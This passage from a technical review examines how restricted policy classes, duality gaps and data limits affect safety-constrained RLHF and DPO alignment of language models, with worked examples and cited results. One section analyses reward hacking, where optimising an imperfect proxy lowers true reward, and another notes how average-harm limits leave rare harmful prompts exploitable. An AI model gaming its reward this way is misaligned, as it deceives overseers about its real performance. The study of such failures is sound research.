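*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) derives an explicit formula for $D(\lambda)$ from it. A developer can then find the best $\lambda$ before training any policy, and train only once. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) trains for helpfulness first and safety second, or the reverse. When any policy is allowed, the order doesn't matter, because each stage multiplies the probabilities by its own exponential factor. A restricted policy may be unable to apply the first factor exactly, in which case the second stage starts from the wrong policy.

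The earlier policy with two prompts and one parameter shows how a harm penalty computed in advance can fail. This policy has to answer the harmless question and the dangerous request equally often. The rewards, $\beta$ and the reference policy are the same as before. Each answer to the dangerous request counts as one unit of harm, the two prompts are equally common, and the limit on average harm is 0.15.

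| Policy | Answers harmless question | Answers dangerous request | Expected harm | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of all policies | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| One parameter, price from the unrestricted problem ($\lambda=0$) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| One parameter, its own best price ($\lambda\approx2.7$) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

The best unrestricted policy stays within the harm limit even without a penalty for harm, so the one-shot method sets the penalty to zero. The restricted policy trained with no penalty causes twice the permitted harm. Raising the penalty to 2.7 brings it within the limit, but it then refuses 70% of harmless questions. If the developer also required the model to answer at least half of the harmless questions, no restricted policy would meet both requirements, although the best unrestricted policy would easily meet them.

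There is no duality gap within this class, because mixing two answering probabilities gives another probability that the class can express. The restricted policy does worse only because no policy in the class treats the two prompts differently.

### A limit that no price can reach

A duality gap appears with the three-response policy that Gopalan and colleagues use, whose probabilities are proportional to $[e^t, e^{-t}, 1]$. Suppose the first response is helpful but risky (reward 1, harm 1), the second is a refusal (reward 0, harm 0), and the third is useless and risky (reward 0, harm 1). The objective has no KL penalty, and expected harm can be at most 0.5.

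With no restriction on the set of policies, the best policy gives the first two responses equal probability and earns 0.5. The one-parameter class can't do this because moderate values of $t$ give the third response substantial probability. Its best policy within the limit has $t\approx-0.48$, gives the three responses probabilities of 0.19, 0.50 and 0.31, and earns 0.19.

Training with a penalty on harm won't find even that policy. The best choice is to push $t$ as high as possible and always give the risky answer if the penalty's weight is below 1, and to push $t$ as low as possible and always refuse if it is above 1. A method that adjusts the weight based on measured harm would swing between the two.

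The developer could keep both extreme models and pick one at random for each request, which would earn 0.5. Randomising this way closes a duality gap, but it wouldn't help in the two-prompt example, because every mixture still treats both prompts alike.

### Bounds on the cost of restriction

Paternain and colleagues argue that using a parametric policy loses almost nothing if the policy class is near-universal. A class is near-universal if, for every policy, some setting of the parameters comes within $\epsilon$ of it in every state, where distance is the sum of absolute differences in action probabilities and is at most 2. Over many steps, the resulting error in how often the policy visits each state and action is at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, this bound is 1.

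This condition is much stronger than the usual universal approximation theorem, because one class of fixed size has to approximate every policy. The two-prompt class has $\epsilon = 1$, because none of its policies is at a distance of less than 1 from a policy that always answers one prompt and always refuses the other. Large models also fail the condition if there are enough prompts. By the earlier counting argument, some rule for which prompts to refuse is then at a distance of at least 1 from every setting of the model.

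*Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* (2025) extends the analysis to language models with a KL penalty. It measures the restriction by a parametrisation gap $\nu$ and proves that the best value over all policies, $P^*$, and the dual value over the parametric class, $D_\Theta$, differ by order $\nu$.

A short argument shows what else this difference depends on. Suppose that for every price, the class contains a policy close enough to $\pi_\lambda$ that its expected harm is off by at most $M\nu$, and its penalised reward by at most $M\nu$. Restriction then lowers $D(\lambda)$ by at most $(1+\lambda)M\nu$. The part proportional to $\lambda$ has the same effect as tightening the harm limit by $M\nu$, so

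$$0 \le P^* - D_\Theta \le (1+\lambda_\nu)\,M\nu,$$

where $\lambda_\nu$ is the best price under the tighter limit. The bound is therefore weakest when the limit is hard to meet, because the price of harm is then high. This argument needs the class to come close only to the policies $\pi_\lambda$, which is a weaker condition than near-universality. Even so, checking it for a language model would mean computing $\pi_\lambda$, which requires a sum over every possible response.

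A small difference between $P^*$ and $D_\Theta$ doesn't show that the class contains a good policy. In the three-response example, both are 0.5, yet no single policy within the limit has a reward above 0.19. *Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* therefore also bounds how far the trained policy's reward and harm can be from those of the constrained optimum. These bounds are of order $\sqrt\nu$, which is larger than $\nu$ when $\nu$ is small.

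The square root comes from the KL penalty. By the identity behind DPO, a policy whose penalised objective is $s$ below that of $\pi_\lambda$ has an average divergence from $\pi_\lambda$ of $s/\beta$. By Pinsker's inequality, the two policies' probabilities can differ by up to $\sqrt{2s/\beta}$ in total. With $s = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this is 0.45, and the probability of a harmful response could be higher than under $\pi_\lambda$ by half of this, about 0.22. The guarantee on harm is much looser than the guarantee on the objective, and it weakens as $\beta$ falls.

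### Does recomputing the price help?

The method in *Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* trains a policy with the current penalty weight on harm, adjusts the weight according to how well the policy meets the limit, and trains again. It is meant to correct a weakness of one-shot methods, whose weight may not be the best one for the policies a network can express. In the two-prompt example, repeated adjustment would raise the weight from 0 to about 2.7, because it responds to the harm the restricted policy actually causes. In the three-response example, the policy would still swing between always giving the risky answer and always refusing.

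Repeatedly adjusting the weight on the safety constraint also corrects for errors unrelated to capacity. The one-shot method estimates this weight from a finite set of the reference model's responses, and its final training run may stop short of the optimum. If repeated adjustment beats a one-shot method in an experiment, the restricted policy class is therefore only one possible cause. Repeating the comparison with larger policy classes would help separate the causes, because if restriction is responsible, the one-shot method should miss the safety target by less as the class grows.

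Repeated training takes a lot of compute. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, instead update the policy together with the multiplier that penalises constraint violations, using a prediction of the next step to damp oscillations. They criticise one-shot methods for assuming an optimum that a real network may be unable to reach. They prove that their final policy converges to the constrained optimum when all policies are allowed, but only to a neighbourhood of it when policies are parametric.

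The size of that neighbourhood depends on an error $\epsilon_{\mathrm{approx}}$ in each update, which they attribute to sampling and numerical approximation and expect to vanish with large enough batches. The neighbourhood does not always vanish with the error, because some policy classes have no optimal policy and price for the method to find. With a small KL penalty and a limit on $t$, the three-response class appears to meet their stated assumptions, but its duality gap means that no policy and price are each optimal given the other. The theorem seems to need a further assumption that such a pair exists.

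Their smallest experiment tests optimisation, not limited capacity, because the policy can assign any probabilities to the two responses to its single prompt. The standard method of simultaneous updates still fails to converge, while theirs does. In a larger test on a 7-billion-parameter model, their method achieved higher helpfulness and safety scores than the standard method, but they deliberately chose step sizes at which the standard method is unstable.

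*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) still derives its Lagrange multiplier from strong duality over all policies, but it keeps the base model frozen and applies the multiplier during generation. The assumption that all policies are available is easier to defend here, because the final policy combines the model with external scores and doesn't have to fit inside one network. Sampling exactly from the combined distribution is still impractical for long responses, so an approximation error remains.

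### Safe on average

A policy that fully meets a limit on average cost may still be unsafe on some prompts. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, give an example with two prompts, where costs above zero count as unsafe. If the responses have costs of −10 and 5, the average is −2.5 and the constraint holds, but the second response is unsafe. They call this offsetting of unsafe responses by safe ones "safety compensation".

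Their method, RePO, counts every negative cost as zero, so that very safe responses can't offset unsafe ones. They compared it with *Safe RLHF* and scored the responses with the same cost model that they had used to train RePO:

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% |
| | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% |
| | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% |
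| Llama 3.2 3B | Supervised only | 7.51 | 41.6% |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% |
| | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% |

After Safe RLHF, the smaller model's average cost was well below the limit, yet 23% of its responses were unsafe. RePO did better on both models, but it also had a lower average cost. Running Safe RLHF with a stricter limit would show how much of the improvement comes from ignoring negative costs. The results also depend on the judge and the prompts. On a different set of prompts, GPT-4 rated only 51% of the Alpaca model's responses safe after Safe RLHF, and 72% after RePO.

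A limit on average harm can allow very harmful responses to rare prompts, even when no harm score is negative. Suppose harm ranges from 0 to 1 and a model's average harm is at most 0.001. If one kind of request makes up one in 10,000 prompts, the model could respond to it as harmfully as possible every time and add only 0.0001 to the average. A malicious user could then get the harmful response by sending that request on purpose.

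Peng and colleagues therefore state the goal as a limit on every response to every prompt. They note that strong duality is likely to fail for such strict constraints, because Slater's condition may not hold. A standard language model also can't meet the goal exactly, because it gives every response some positive probability. A more realistic limit on the probability of an unsafe response can still make a restricted class of policies less helpful. If the two-prompt policy may answer the dangerous request at most 1% of the time, it can answer the harmless question at most 1% of the time too. If each prompt had its own parameter, the limit on one would not affect the other.

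*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model meets even the limit on expected harm. It adds a guarantee that holds with high probability, but this still applies to expected harm. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues for guarantees on individual responses and replaces the adjustable weight on harm with a fixed penalty.

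### When a smaller set of policies helps

A restricted policy may be unable to exploit an error in its reward model. In the earlier citation example, the fitted reward rises with every citation, but the best answer has only one. A policy that can write up to ten citations writes all ten, while a policy that can write at most one gives the best answer.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when optimising an imperfect proxy can never do harm. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable on a set of policies if one policy in the set scores strictly higher than another on the proxy but strictly lower on the true reward. Otherwise the pair is unhackable, and switching to a policy in the set with a higher proxy score can never lower the true reward.

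One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth a reward of 1. The eight policies are the possible combinations of rooms to clean. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen is unhackable on this set, because ignoring the kitchen can make two policies tie but never reverses their true order. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which has a higher true reward.

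The first proxy also becomes hackable once the robot can randomize its actions. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, earns 0.5 on average under both rewards. Cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy but 1 under the true reward, so switching from the kitchen to the attic half the time raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies, some change in policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, unless one reward is constant or both rank every policy identically. Expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state, so outside those exceptions, a small change in behaviour can raise one reward and lower the other. The set of all stochastic policies contains every small enough change around any policy that uses all its actions. The set of policies that are nearly optimal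 under the proxy and the set of nearly deterministic policies also contain every small enough change around some of their policies, so restricting attention to either set doesn't help.

A finite set of policies contains only finitely many comparisons. If the true reward is gradually changed until it reverses one of them, a tie occurs before the first reversal. The reward at that tie is an unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small omission in this theorem, which must exclude the case where all the policies lie on a single line. In that case, the first tie makes every policy equal, so the proxy is constant.

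A network stored in a computer has finitely many settings, so the theorem applies to it. But the theorem only guarantees that some unhackable proxy exists, and gives no reason to expect a learned reward model to be one. A large network can express so many policies that many of them will be extremely close in value, and the first tie may come after a tiny change to the true reward. The proxy would then have to be almost perfect. If the parameters are treated as continuous, a network with too few of them to make every small change to its policy falls under neither theorem. Skalse and colleagues show by example that some such policy sets allow an unhackable proxy and others don't.

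Unhackability is also easy to achieve on a set of policies too small to matter. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves it for a set of two, the reference policy and the optimised policy. The optimised policy therefore cannot be better than the reference policy under the proxy reward but worse under the true reward, but the result does not cover any other policies.

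An unhackable proxy also does not guarantee a safe policy. In the two-prompt example without a KL penalty, suppose the proxy wrongly values answering the dangerous request at +1 instead of −1. Over all policies, this proxy is hackable, because answering more dangerous requests raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. When one shared parameter sets the probability of answering both prompts, both rewards rise with that probability. They therefore rank these policies identically, which makes the proxy unhackable, but optimising either reward produces a model that answers every dangerous request.

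## How can one tell whether a real model fails for lack of capacity?

A model fails for lack of capacity if the failure persists with unlimited clean data and a better optimiser, but disappears when the same starting model gets more trainable parameters. Few studies of language models test all of these conditions. Many compare networks of different sizes, which also learned different things in pretraining, or compare training methods that see different data. The available evidence suggests that large networks have ample capacity for the preference datasets developers now use, but it does not show whether these networks can represent people's preferences on every prompt.

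### What each explanation predicts

Preference training can fail for at least six reasons. The table shows how the error on the trained policy's own responses should change when a researcher varies one factor and holds the rest fixed.

| Cause | More trainable parameters, same starting model | More comparisons of the same kind | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little capacity | Falls | Levels off too high | Levels off too high |
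| Poor optimisation | Could go either way | Little change | Falls, perhaps only with a new learning rate |
| Too little data | Could go either way | Falls | Falls, then rises |
| Poor coverage | Hard to predict | Little change, though new kinds of pair help | Little change |
| Wrong labels | No lasting gain | Random mistakes average out, consistent ones don't | Falls, then rises |
| Flawed objective | Little change | Little change | Little change, or rises |

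Lack of capacity and a flawed objective look alike if only the data and training time vary. Adding trainable parameters separates them.

Switching to a larger pretrained model is less informative because it changes more than the number of parameters. The larger model also has better features, so it needs less data, and its reference policy is different. The switch could therefore reduce the error in almost every row.

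### Why trained models rank many pairs wrongly

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi et al., 2024) measured how often a model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. Most of the preference-tuned models tested did so for fewer than 60% of pairs on common datasets. This ranking accuracy differs from the accuracy of DPO's implicit reward, which compares each probability with the reference policy's. DPO training can raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one on every pair and still leave many pairs ranked wrongly if the reference policy strongly favoured the rejected responses.

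Chen and colleagues therefore calculated how well a perfectly trained model would do. If a share $\alpha$ of annotators prefers $y_w$, the closed-form optimum gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The idealised ranking accuracy is the share of pairs for which this ratio exceeds 1. With $\beta = 0.1$ and 75% agreement, the last factor is $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, so the optimum ranks the pair correctly unless the reference policy makes the rejected response more than 59,000 times as probable as the preferred one. Ratios this large are not unusual for long texts. A 300-token response reaches one if its tokens are on average 4% more probable than those of an equally long alternative.

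On the AlpacaFarm validation set, four chat models with about 7 billion parameters ranked 40% to 42% of pairs correctly, or 53% to 54% after an adjustment for length. The median idealised accuracies over a range of $\beta$ values were between 73% and 99%. The formula for idealised accuracy assumes unrestricted policies, unlimited data and exact optimisation, so the gap includes errors from limited capacity, limited data and inexact optimisation.

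The idealised figures are probably too high. When all the raters of a pair agreed, Chen and colleagues set $\alpha$ just below 1, which makes the last factor very large. But four raters will all choose the same response 32% of the time even if only 75% of people prefer it.

They ran DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong rankings by the time the validation loss reached its minimum. Accuracy on the training pairs improved substantially only long after that, so lack of capacity was not what had kept the network from correcting those rankings earlier.

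Chen and colleagues attribute the incorrect rankings to the DPO objective. If the reference policy favours the rejected response by a factor of $e^c$, the ranking is correct only once the loss on that pair is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. The loss starts at 0.69 for every pair. With $\beta = 0.1$, it has to fall to 0.29 for $c = 11$ and to 0.009 for $c = 47$. This explains why correcting a ranking is hard, but by their formula the optimum of the same objective ranks most pairs correctly. Training ended before reaching that optimum because the validation loss began to rise, which is the pattern given in the table for too little data. Repeating the run with several times as many comparisons would show whether more rankings change before overfitting begins.

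Higher ranking accuracy doesn't always mean better responses. In the Pythia runs, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising.

Later researchers still use ranking measures. *AMaPO* (2025) mainly uses ranking accuracy to analyse training, because measuring win rates repeatedly takes a lot of resources. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) reports that every ranked-preference method it tested improved the ordering of responses, across several model families and sizes. Its own method had a particularly large advantage on some of the smaller models. This doesn't suggest that the small models had reached a capacity limit, although they also started with more room to improve.

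### A failure that unlimited capacity would not cure

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* describes a hidden assumption in DPO: for every pair in the data, the policy that is optimal for RLHF must give the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. The assumption holds when

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} > -\,\frac{r^*(x,y_w)-r^*(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

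This is the condition for a correct ranking in Chen and colleagues' formula, since under the Bradley-Terry model the reward gap is $\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$.

The earlier example with responses A and B violated this condition even though its policy class was unrestricted. A larger network would only match such a policy more closely. Lowering $\beta$ or starting from a better reference policy would help.

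The paper also claims that DPO and RLHF have different optima when the assumption fails. This doesn't follow, because according to its own appendix, the substitution in DPO's derivation is valid whichever response $\pi^*$ favours. In the example with A and B, the DPO loss is lowest when the implicit reward gap equals the true gap, which gives B a probability of 0.40, the same as under RLHF.

The proof reaches a different result by treating the preferred response as the winner of every comparison. The DPO loss then keeps falling as the gap between the responses grows, so it has no finite optimum. But that happens for any pair with one-sided labels, whether or not the assumption holds. It comes from having a single judgement per pair, and more judgements would correct it.

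For Llama 3 8B Instruct with $\beta = 0.1$, the assumption failed on 45.5% of pairs. An ideal policy would therefore rank only 54.5% correctly, far below Chen and colleagues' idealised figures. The reward gaps probably explain the difference. They averaged only 0.02 (0.20 after division by $\beta$), which corresponds to 50.5% agreement among annotators. If the gaps come from raw scores given by ArmoRM, the reward model behind the dataset's labels, they may not be on the scale that the Bradley-Terry model requires.

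The reference policy's log-ratios were much larger, with a standard deviation of 47. If they are roughly normally distributed, the assumption would fail on more than a third of pairs even with 75% agreement on each pair. So the problem is probably common, though the exact rate is uncertain.

In another experiment, the researchers deliberately worsened the reference policy by training it on the rejected responses from part of the dataset. They then ran DPO and their own method, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), on the rest. CPO adds a margin that is larger when the reference policy gives the responses low probabilities. The win rates below are adjusted for response length.

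| Share of data used to worsen the reference | Pairs violating the assumption | DPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

Both methods used the same 8-billion-parameter network, so its size doesn't explain CPO's lead. Negative reference gaps may not fully explain it either. Replacing those gaps with zero in the DPO loss, while using an undamaged reference, gave a win rate of 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for CPO.

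The paper treats limited capacity as a separate source of error. According to the paper, this error should be small for networks with many more parameters than training examples.

### How much capacity do preference data require?

Large networks usually fit their training pairs. Shi and colleagues trained reward models and DPO policies on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, and all of them reached at least 85% training accuracy, although the network had only 774 million parameters. Mohri and Zhong's experiments, which reached 99.7% ranking accuracy, suggest that even a small adapter can be enough.

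*LoRA Without Regret*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, examines when training an adapter can match training the whole network. LoRA adds a product $BA$ to each weight matrix. The rank $r$, which is the number of columns in $B$ and of rows in $A$, controls the number of trainable parameters. The researchers varied the rank from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and tuned the learning rate separately for each condition.

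"LoRA Without Regret" found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning when it is applied to all the layers, especially the feed-forward ones that hold most of the parameters, and when the adapter has more capacity than the data require. In supervised training, low-rank adapters followed the same learning curve as full fine-tuning at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. This is good evidence of a capacity limit, because the starting model and the data were the same and higher ranks removed the problem. However, the limit made training less efficient rather than stopping the loss at a fixed floor.

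Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems showed no such limit, and even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines attributes this to how little information the training supplies. In the policy-gradient method it used, each attempt at a problem supplies about one bit, roughly whether the answer was correct, so 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supply about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million parameters. Supervised data contain far more information, roughly one bit per token. At 2 bits per parameter, a figure Thinking Machines cites from earlier work, memorising 100 million tokens would take 50 million parameters.

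The same argument applies to DPO, though DPO wasn't tested. Once the two responses are fixed, a comparison adds only which one won, which is at most one bit. UltraFeedback's 340,000 comparisons therefore supply at most 340,000 bits about preferences, and a rank-1 adapter could store about 18 times as much.

The number of trainable parameters is an imperfect measure of capacity. LoRA adapters on only the attention layers did worse than adapters on only the feed-forward layers, even though they had more parameters (250 million against 240 million). Large batches also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and a higher rank didn't help, so that loss came from optimisation rather than a lack of capacity.

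Changing the rank can have other effects too. *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank* credits LoRA's success to a bias towards low-rank updates, which keeps changes small and close to the pretrained structure. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structure. A low-rank adapter may generalise better than a high-rank one because it is more constrained, and lack of capacity is only one possible reason when it generalises worse.

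### Why fitting the training set isn't enough

Realizability depends on every possible prompt and response. Fitting the training set requires much less, because the model can use incidental details of the responses to memorize which one won in each comparison.

Suppose annotators prefer whichever response multiplies two ten-digit numbers correctly. A small reward model could memorise the winners of 1,000 such comparisons. To rank every possible pair, it would have to multiply, which may be impossible with any setting of its parameters. The bit count has the same limitation, because it measures how much the model can learn from the labels, not how complicated the preferences behind them are.

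A model with enough capacity may still predict new pairs poorly because it has seen too few examples. Training on larger and larger sets of comparisons can distinguish this problem from a lack of capacity. As the dataset grows, memorising it becomes harder, so the training loss rises while the loss on new pairs falls. With a good optimiser, both losses approach the lowest loss that the model class can reach.

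One must then compare that level with the loss caused by annotator disagreement, which no model can avoid. Most preference datasets record only one judgement per pair, so nobody knows how large this loss is. Repeated judgements of a few thousand pairs would give an estimate. Even if the two levels matched, the result would hold only on average.

### Studies that vary model size

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that some preference pairs exceed a model's capacity and make DPO worse. They trained models on half of a dataset, measured the loss on each pair in the other half, and called pairs with a high loss difficult. When they trained models on pairs in order from easy to difficult, performance peaked, then fell as training reached the most difficult pairs.

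Three other explanations were tested on a 7-billion-parameter model. Flipping the labels of the most difficult 40% of pairs, mixing randomly chosen pairs into each batch and changing the learning rate all failed to prevent the fall. When the experiment was repeated with Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, the best stopping point was after 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model and after 81% for the 14-billion-parameter one.

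The study tests more rival causes than most, but its results don't establish a capacity limit. Flipping labels helps only if most of them are wrong. If annotators were almost evenly split on the difficult pairs, the flipped labels would be as uninformative as the originals. A pair's position in the ordering also determines how long the model has trained when it reaches that pair, so a model that overfits later would also peak later. The dataset's roughly 7,000 labels contain at most about 7,000 bits, a tiny amount for a network with 3 billion parameters. A direct test would be to train the smallest model on the difficult pairs alone until the loss stopped falling. If it fitted them, that would show the pairs are hard to predict from the other pairs rather than impossible for the model to represent.

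Results for reward models are mixed:

- *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) found that larger reward networks usually did better, but that the sizes converged as the amount of preference data grew.
- *RM-R1* (2025) points out that in two families of ordinary reward models, versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters beat versions with 20 or 27 billion. Its own reward models, which reason in text before judging, improved steadily from 7 to 32 billion.
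- *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained a policy of 4 billion parameters with judges of 0.6 to 14 billion. Larger judges generally gave better policies, even when they were larger than the policy. Among judges that reason first, however, the one with 8 billion parameters did slightly better than the one with 14 billion.

The convergence in the first study is evidence against a capacity limit. If the smaller networks had been unable to represent the preferences, they would still have performed worse than the larger ones when given more data. The second and third studies show that size can matter, but their larger models also learned more in pretraining. For instance, a larger judge may do better because it learned more mathematics, even if a smaller network could in principle represent the same judgements.

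*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* also estimates the effect of each model's size. For judges that answer without reasoning, doubling the policy's size added 176 Elo points, and doubling the judge's size added 136. On the standard Elo scale, these gains correspond to win rates of 73% and 69% against the smaller version. The estimates come from only 16 combinations of models.

A lack of data can also look like a capacity limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a simple model in which the reward of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A dataset of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ responses, and a policy can only gain by choosing the best of those. Its gain over the reference policy is therefore at most

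$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2M)\}},$$

where $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. (The full version also includes the share of responses that suit a given prompt.) This limit applies to any policy, however expressive.

If $K$ is large, increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the limit only from $4.2\sigma$ to $5.2\sigma$. Someone who saw performance grow this slowly could easily conclude that the model was too small.

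Aouad and colleagues tested the formula on real text. They had a reward model with 70 billion parameters label up to 300,000 comparisons, and trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the labels. At all three sizes, a curve of the predicted form explained at least 97% of the variation. Slow improvement alone is therefore not evidence that a reward model is too small.

### Comparing DPO with reinforcement learning

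Shi and colleagues cite two large comparisons from 2024 to support their theory. Xu and colleagues found that RLHF beat DPO on safety and programming tasks when it had a perfect reward signal, and Ivison and colleagues found that RLHF can beat DPO when the reward model is good. Shi and colleagues interpret both results as cases where the policy class is too small.

Neither result isolates the effect of capacity. A perfect reward signal, such as running a program's tests, evaluates the policy's own responses during training, which gives RLHF information that DPO's fixed comparisons lack. Poor coverage would therefore also explain the results. Shi and colleagues' layer-freezing experiments come closer because they vary only the trainable part of the policy, but the methods they compare also received different information.

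*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared eight methods in a shared codebase on Qwen2.5 models of four sizes. The reinforcement learning methods were variants of GRPO, which scores several answers to one question and compares each score with the group's average. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K's school mathematics problems that each of five models answered correctly in the required format. SGRPO was the best of the GRPO variants.

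| Method | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion (LoRA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| Supervised training | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |

If DPO fell behind reinforcement learning because small policies lack capacity, it should trail by the most in the smallest model. Instead, DPO was slightly ahead at 0.5 billion parameters and 9 points behind at 1.5 billion. The comparison covers only these two sizes because there are no reinforcement learning results for the two larger models.

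SimPO went from worst to best as the models grew. Li attributes this to scale, because LoRA and full fine-tuning gave similar results at 3 billion parameters. But the 3-billion-parameter model mostly failed on format. Before training, it got 62.9% of the problems right when Li accepted answers in any format, but only 10.7% under the strict rule. After DPO with LoRA, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 68 points higher than the 3-billion-parameter model, but it had already led by 65 points before training. DPO's scores at 3 billion parameters, 16.0% with LoRA and 14.4% with full fine-tuning, do suggest that the number of trainable parameters didn't limit it at that size.

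Li also trained 20 variants of the DPO loss at 1.5 billion parameters, with five random seeds each. None was significantly better than ordinary DPO after correction for multiple comparisons. This is some evidence that a flawed objective isn't the main problem on this task, but the experiment doesn't test capacity, because the network was the same for every variant.

### An experiment that would isolate capacity

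The main difficulty with real preferences is that nobody knows whether the target lies inside the model class. A researcher can avoid this by building the target from a model of known capacity. Take a language model as the reference policy and train a LoRA adapter of rank 16 on ordinary preference data. Call the result the teacher, $\pi_T$, and define the true reward as

$$r^*(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_T(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

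The best policy for this reward is $\pi_T$. By the identity behind DPO, any other policy falls short of the optimum by $\beta$ times its average KL divergence from $\pi_T$. Researchers could estimate this shortfall from the trained policy's responses, without a judge.

They would then use DPO to train students with ranks from 1 to 64, all starting from the same reference policy and with adapters on the same matrices as the teacher's. Every student of rank 16 or higher can represent the teacher exactly. Students of lower rank generally can't. Four controls would deal with the rival explanations:

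- **Data and labels.** Each batch uses new pairs of responses and the exact preference probabilities implied by $r^*$, so no label is wrong and no pair repeats. Training continues until more data stop helping.
- **Optimisation.** The researchers tune the learning rate for each rank and use several random seeds. They also start some low-rank students from the best low-rank approximation of the teacher's adapter. If those end up closer to the teacher, ordinary training was not finding the best setting.
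- **Coverage.** They first sample both responses from the reference policy, then repeat the experiment with responses from the teacher and the current student mixed in.
- **Side effects of rank.** All students of rank 16 or higher contain the target, so any differences among them must come from something other than capacity.

If capacity were the limit, the shortfall would level off above zero for low-rank students and fall to zero for students of rank 16 or higher. If high-rank students also fell short, their shortfall would have another cause. Training more students with RLHF, using a reward model fitted to the same comparisons, would show whether RLHF loses less than DPO when the policy is too small.

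The projection result of Gopalan and colleagues implies that, with unlimited data, the proportions of different comparisons affect DPO's solution only if the target is outside the policy class. As a further check, the researchers could train each student twice on the same preferences, with one kind of pair ten times as common in the second run. The two policies should agree at rank 16 and above and differ at lower ranks.

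This check doesn't require knowing the true reward, so developers could also try it on human data. Any two runs will differ on small datasets, so the difference would have to persist as the data grow. If preferences violate the Bradley-Terry model, the solution will also depend on the proportions, however large the trained model is. This dependence would point to capacity only if it shrinks as trainable parameters are added.

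A rank-16 teacher may be much simpler than human preferences. A harder version of the test could use a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the target, as Aouad and colleagues did, with labels drawn from known Bradley-Terry probabilities. We would then know the lowest possible loss, but not whether a smaller reward model could reach it. If models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters all approached that loss with enough data, they would have enough capacity for a target of that complexity, at least on the kinds of prompts tested. If the smaller ones levelled off above it, repeating the runs with adapters of different ranks on one base model would help show whether capacity or pretraining was the cause.
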